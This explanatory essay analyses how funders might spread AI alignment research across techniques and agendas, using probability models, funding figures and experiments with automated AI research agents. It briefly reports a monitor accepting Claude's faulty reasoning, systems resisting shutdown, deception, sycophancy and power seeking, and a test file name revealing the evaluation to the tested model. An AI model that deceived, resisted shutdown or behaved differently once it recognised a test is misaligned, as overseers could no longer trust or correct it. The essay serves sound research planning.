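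Counting failure modes can mislead even when the entries are right, because some failure modes are much more likely than others. Suppose two techniques share five failure modes, each with an independent 2 percent chance. The chance that at least one occurs is about 10 percent. Two techniques that share only one failure mode, with a 20 percent chance, are more likely to fail together. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and uncertain. A funder could improve on it by asking several experts to estimate the probabilities separately, much as Lo and colleagues asked scientists to rate pairs of Alzheimer's drug targets.

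The comparison also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and governance. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they work so differently from the seven techniques. A complete set of protections could therefore be more varied than the seven techniques alone. But monitoring and training can also fail together, as they did when a monitor accepted Claude's faulty reasoning.

Developers can also keep a technique in reserve. Dung and Mai, for example, describe a training method designed to produce AI systems that don't resist being shut down, which developers could adopt if ordinary training began to produce systems that resist. A reserve technique helps only if developers notice in time that the current one is failing. Suppose the current technique has a 20 percent chance of failing, and the reserve would then work half the time. The reserve raises the chance of success by 10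 percentage points if developers always notice the failure in time, but by only 4 points if they notice it 40 percent of the time.

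## Dividing alignment effort among rival research agendas

The seven techniques that Dung and Mai compared are a small part of alignment research. A research agenda is a programme of work built on a particular idea of how to make AI systems safe. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* estimates that there are about 70 agendas and that the field is growing by about 20 percent a year. These estimates come from an annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, in which each entry received only about two hours of work.

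### Where people and money go

Seventy agendas give fewer than seventy independent chances of success. More than 500 people work on one of them, iterative alignment, which involves repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its outputs. Most are at AI companies, on the teams that refine models after their main training. By comparison, about 620 people worked at organisations doing technical AI safety research in September 2025, a count that includes only 85 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the two groups hardly overlap, about 45 percent of some 1,100 people were working on this one agenda. The field looks much more varied if iterative alignment is not counted as safety research.

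The 620 were also spread unevenly. About 122 worked at organisations that specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 100 at organisations that mainly test models. Only 11 worked at organisations that specialise in control, the study of how to get safe work out of models that may be misaligned, and 8 at organisations that specialise in the mathematical foundations of agency. These figures are rough because each organisation is counted in only one category and many university researchers are missing.

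Agendas also cluster around certain problems. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems*, 24 agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six address goal-directed systems' tendency to resist being shut down or changed.

Some agendas use different methods but rest on the same assumptions. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the *Inoculation prompting* entry describes asking a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn to misbehave more generally, and the *Inference-time* entry on steering describes adjusting a model's internal representations while it runs. Both entries list the same assumptions in the same words, including that deception is hard for a model without practice and that alignment is a superficial feature. The reviewers may have written one list for a whole group of agendas, but a funder who backed both methods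 still should not treat them as independent.

Money for the field is growing much faster than the number of researchers. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It is also making larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation doing rigorous alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on control.

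The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, spreads its money more widely. *The Alignment Project* (UK AI Security Institute) reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The single grant to Resolution is more than four times as large as that whole round. The institute shortlisted 101 of over 800 applications, which came from 42 countries. The winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

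OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that AI companies are well placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI wants outsiders to do "uncorrelated work" that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working on more capable systems.

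This is the argument from marginal value, since work that rests on different premises from the dominant methods is most useful when those methods fail. But OpenAI's money paid for more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved, without changing how the fund chose projects. The institute screened applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. An innovative project can still depend on the same premises as existing work, so these criteria alone do not ensure that the projects are uncorrelated.

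### The case for spreading effort

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that research groups should work from different assumptions because nobody knows what future AI systems will look like. Researchers who expect them to resemble today's systems tend to run experiments on current ones, while those who don't are more likely to work on theory or alternative designs. Researchers also disagree about whether to specify human preferences directly or have a system learn them, and whether a modular system would be safer than a unified one.

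On this view, a project is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Krakovna's example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. The assumptions must be reasonable because an agenda that nobody else pursues adds little if its premises are almost certainly false. Krakovna also suggested that funders could hold a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check, which would stop reviewers with similar tastes from always choosing similar projects.

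Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, adds that there may be too little time to try agendas one after another. He recommends pursuing agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", much as Dung and Mai do for techniques. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of research leads, people who can work out which danger an agenda addresses and how the work would reduce it. Hiring more engineers can speed up an existing agenda, but starting another usually requires another lead. Coefficient Giving likewise says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a funder that wants more variety may have to train leads before it can fund them.

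Other advocates point to the number of ideas that nobody has tried. If each of 100 neglected approaches independently has a 1 percent chance of being crucial, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99 percent. But this calculation leaves out the cost of trying them all and the difficulty of recognising the one that works. It also assumes independence. If all the approaches depended on a single premise with a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that any was crucial could not exceed 20 percent.

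### Ten teams and three families of agendas

Suppose a funder has ten teams to divide among three families of agendas, each with its own premise:

- **Training:** methods like today's will still work on much more capable systems. This has a 50 percent chance of being true.
- **Interpretability:** researchers can learn to read a model's internal workings well enough to make it safe. This has a 20 percent chance.
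- **Theory:** mathematicians can find proofs that guarantee safety. This has a 10 percent chance.

These probabilities are invented. Suppose also that the premises are independent, that one success in any family is enough, and that each team has a 30 percent chance of success if its family's premise is true. As in the shared-premise model, a family with n teams and a premise of probability s succeeds with probability

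s(1 − 0.7ⁿ).

The portfolio fails only if all three families fail. The last column of the table shows the results if each team's chance of success is 60 percent instead.

| Teams on training, interpretability and theory | Chance of success at 30% per team | Chance of success at 60% per team |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| 9, 1, 0 | 51.1% | 56.0% |
| 8, 2, 0 | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| 7, 3, 0 | 53.0% | 59.3% |
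| 6, 3, 1 | 52.9% | 61.6% |
| 5, 3, 2 | 51.9% | 62.4% |
| 4, 3, 3 | 49.7% | 62.2% |

If each team has a 30 percent chance of success when its agenda's premise is true, the best split is seven teams on training, three on interpretability and none on the third agenda. Starting with all ten teams on training, moving one to interpretability gives more than half of the possible gain, and moving two gives almost 90 percent. The tenth training team adds only 0.6 percentage points to the overall chance of success, because at least one of the other nine will probably succeed if the premise is true. The first interpretability team adds 3.1 points, although its premise is much less likely to be true.

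A nearly equal split takes too many teams away from the most promising family, so it is only about one point better than putting every team on training. The best split with one theory team is within 0.1 points of the best split without one, so the funder could reasonably decide whether to include theory on other grounds, such as whether a good theory team is available.

At 60 percent per team, the best split is five, three and two, and its advantage over putting everyone on training grows from about four points to twelve. A few strong teams can then find most of what a family has to offer, so additional teams are more useful elsewhere. The case for spreading teams across families is stronger when returns within a family diminish faster.

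The result changes if families share a premise. Suppose training and interpretability both depend on future AI systems resembling today's language models, and there is a 60 percent chance that they will. Each family's overall chance of having a true premise stays the same, and each team's chance stays at 30 percent. Putting seven teams on training, three on interpretability and none on theory now gives a 49.0 percent chance of success, barely more than putting all ten on training. The best split becomes seven on training, one on interpretability and two on theory, with a 50.0 percent chance. Theory gets more teams than interpretability, even though its premise is half as likely to be true, because it can still succeed if future systems are very different from today's.

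### Objections to spreading

The funder in the ten-team example spreads the teams across agendas only to raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Some alignment researchers reject the comparison with finance because a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe wants the highest chance of success, not a steadier return, but that objection doesn't apply to this example.

A more serious objection is that alignment research may have increasing returns, at least at first. A lone researcher in a new area has nobody to learn from, and a half-finished safety method may be useless. Resolution makes a similar case for its large grant, saying it needs "a critical mass" of excellent researchers working closely together. Its plan covers several interacting research areas, so a large grant to one organisation can still pay for some variety.

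Increasing returns weaken the case for small hedges more than the case for spreading effort. Suppose each family in the example achieves nothing with fewer than five teams, and the other assumptions stay the same. Assigning seven teams to training and three to interpretability would then waste the three interpretability teams and lower the chance of success to 45.9 percent. Assigning five to each would raise it to 51.3 percent, compared with 48.6 percent if all ten worked on training. If each family needed at least six teams, ten teams would be enough for only one, and the funder should choose training.

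Kidd argues that alignment organisations should stay small, because those that outgrow their managers' capacity lose focus. An agenda might therefore need many researchers, but not all in one organisation. A funder could test this by checking whether teams in the same area regularly use one another's results. If they do not, a larger group may add little beyond extra attempts.

Researchers also have different strengths. Someone excellent at interpretability may be mediocre at theory, and moving that person for the sake of variety could waste a rare skill. Suppose that, in the example, a team that moves from training to interpretability has a 15 percent chance of success if the premise is true, instead of 30 percent. The best split is still seven, three and none, but the chance of success is 50.1 percent, only 1.5 points higher than if everyone stayed on training. The cost of moving the teams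 could easily outweigh that gain. The Alignment Project avoids much of this problem by recruiting people whose strengths already lie outside the dominant methods.

Others see agreement among researchers as a good sign. Alignment researchers with very different starting points have sometimes ended up working on nearly the same problem, such as how people form concepts. If each independently found this to be the central problem, asking some to switch merely for variety would waste what they had learned.

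Agreement among researchers is weaker evidence when they have influenced one another, as with the copied clues in the sixteen-box model. Suppose an agenda's premise has a 20 percent chance of being true, and a researcher is twice as likely to choose the agenda when the premise is true as when it is false. If three researchers choose it independently, the chance that the premise is true rises to 67 percent. If two of them were following the first, it rises only to 33 percent. Alignment researchers read one another's work, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between.

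Even strong agreement rarely justifies putting every team on the same agenda. If agreement raised the estimated chance that the training premise was true from 50 to 80 percent, the best split in the example would be nine teams on training, one on another agenda and none on the third. But that split would beat putting all ten teams on training by only about 0.4 points.

### Cheaper attempts and shared blind spots

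AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves, which makes each attempt cheaper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as research agents, each costing about $22 an hour. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings.

If such agents doubled each team's chance of success in the ten-team example from 30 to 60 percent, the best split would be broader, as the table shows. Further attempts would soon stop helping. Even an unlimited number of teams across the three families could not raise the chance of success above 64 percent, because there is a 36 percent chance that all three premises are false. As attempts become cheaper, the funder gains more from finding an agenda with a new premise than from adding teams to existing agendas.

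But agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training could make AI-produced research more correlated than human research. The agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers do not expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

Suppose the agents have a 20 percent chance of sharing a blind spot that ruins every project relying on them. If all ten teams use agents, the best split's chance of success falls from 62.4 to 49.9 percent, below the 53.0 percent the teams could achieve without agents. Agents help only if the chance of such a blind spot is below about 15 percent.

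The funder could instead have some teams work without the agents. Suppose six teams work on training, three on interpretability and one on theory, and three of the training teams and one of the interpretability teams do not use agents. The chance of success is then 55.8 percent, higher than if every team used the agents or none did. Agents built on different models might provide some of the same protection, if the models do not share a blind spot.

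### Whether AI researchers need different directions

Two experiments in 2026 compared AI agents that received a research direction with agents that chose their own. Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000 in total.

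Each of these agents began with a different but vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine received no directions. Its agents soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers, and made much less progress. They still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

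More detailed directions produced worse results. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, many were variations on the same theme, and others failed when the agents tried them. This suggests that a funder should assign agents to broad areas and let them choose their own projects. However, the main comparison involved only one team of each kind, and agents in a team could build on one another's work, so a single lucky discovery could have affected a whole team's result.

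Chen, Wen and Kirchner came to a different conclusion in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (also reported as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct problems such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). In 30 runs, the agents began with an idea from an experienced human researcher, which they could abandon after a fair try. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving each of five agents a different human idea did not help either.

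Left to themselves, the agents mostly followed the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 percent trained the model to prefer some answers over others. But on two of the ten problems, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it performed better.

The results may differ because Wen and colleagues gave their agents broad areas, while Chen and colleagues gave theirs specific ideas. The agents in the later experiment also used a newer model, had a shared survey of earlier research, and worked on problems that already had good published methods. Agents may need less help to spread out when the literature already contains a method that works.

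Chen and colleagues also report that the variety of the agents' ideas did not correlate with their performance. Over a run, variety stayed about the same or fell slightly while scores rose. But scores would tend to rise anyway as the agents improved their methods, so this does not show how well a more varied group would have done. In a more direct test, a judge rejected any method that was not novel enough. The resulting methods scored at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks. In broader audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

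Human researchers also proposed methods for these problems. Anthropic reports that, on deception, six of their proposals closed an average of 20 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the agents' best methods closed 85 percent. But the agents' best method was only about 20 percent better than the best human proposal, and under a best-of payoff that comparison matters more than the average. The comparison still favours the agents, which could test and revise about 150 methods, while the human researchers could not revise theirs.

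Neither experiment shows how to divide effort among agendas with different premises. In both, every method was a way of training a model, the agents got a score soon after each attempt, and all of them assumed the benchmarks were sound. For the ten-team example, the experiments are relevant to how to organise teams within the training family, not to how many teams to put on interpretability or theory.

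Another shared premise is that methods developed on small models will work on large ones. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, and found no clear improvement, though they suspect they applied it poorly. The methods in the later study did work on models up to 4.7 times larger. A funder could test this premise early by trying a few methods on a large model before paying for hundreds more on small ones.

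Wen and colleagues hope that agents will take over well-defined problems and free human researchers for vaguer and riskier ones. This would use each group's strengths well, but it could narrow the field. Agents reduce the cost of research most where a benchmark can score the results. A funder who compared agendas by cost per result would then favour those with benchmarks, even if the others had a higher marginal value.

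Bowkis and colleagues expect that, as agents take over more of the research, human researchers will act more like a funding body, reviewing others' work and deciding which directions deserve more resources and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the tasks on which human judgement is unreliable and hard to check, so researchers cannot safely hand it to agents trained on human approval.
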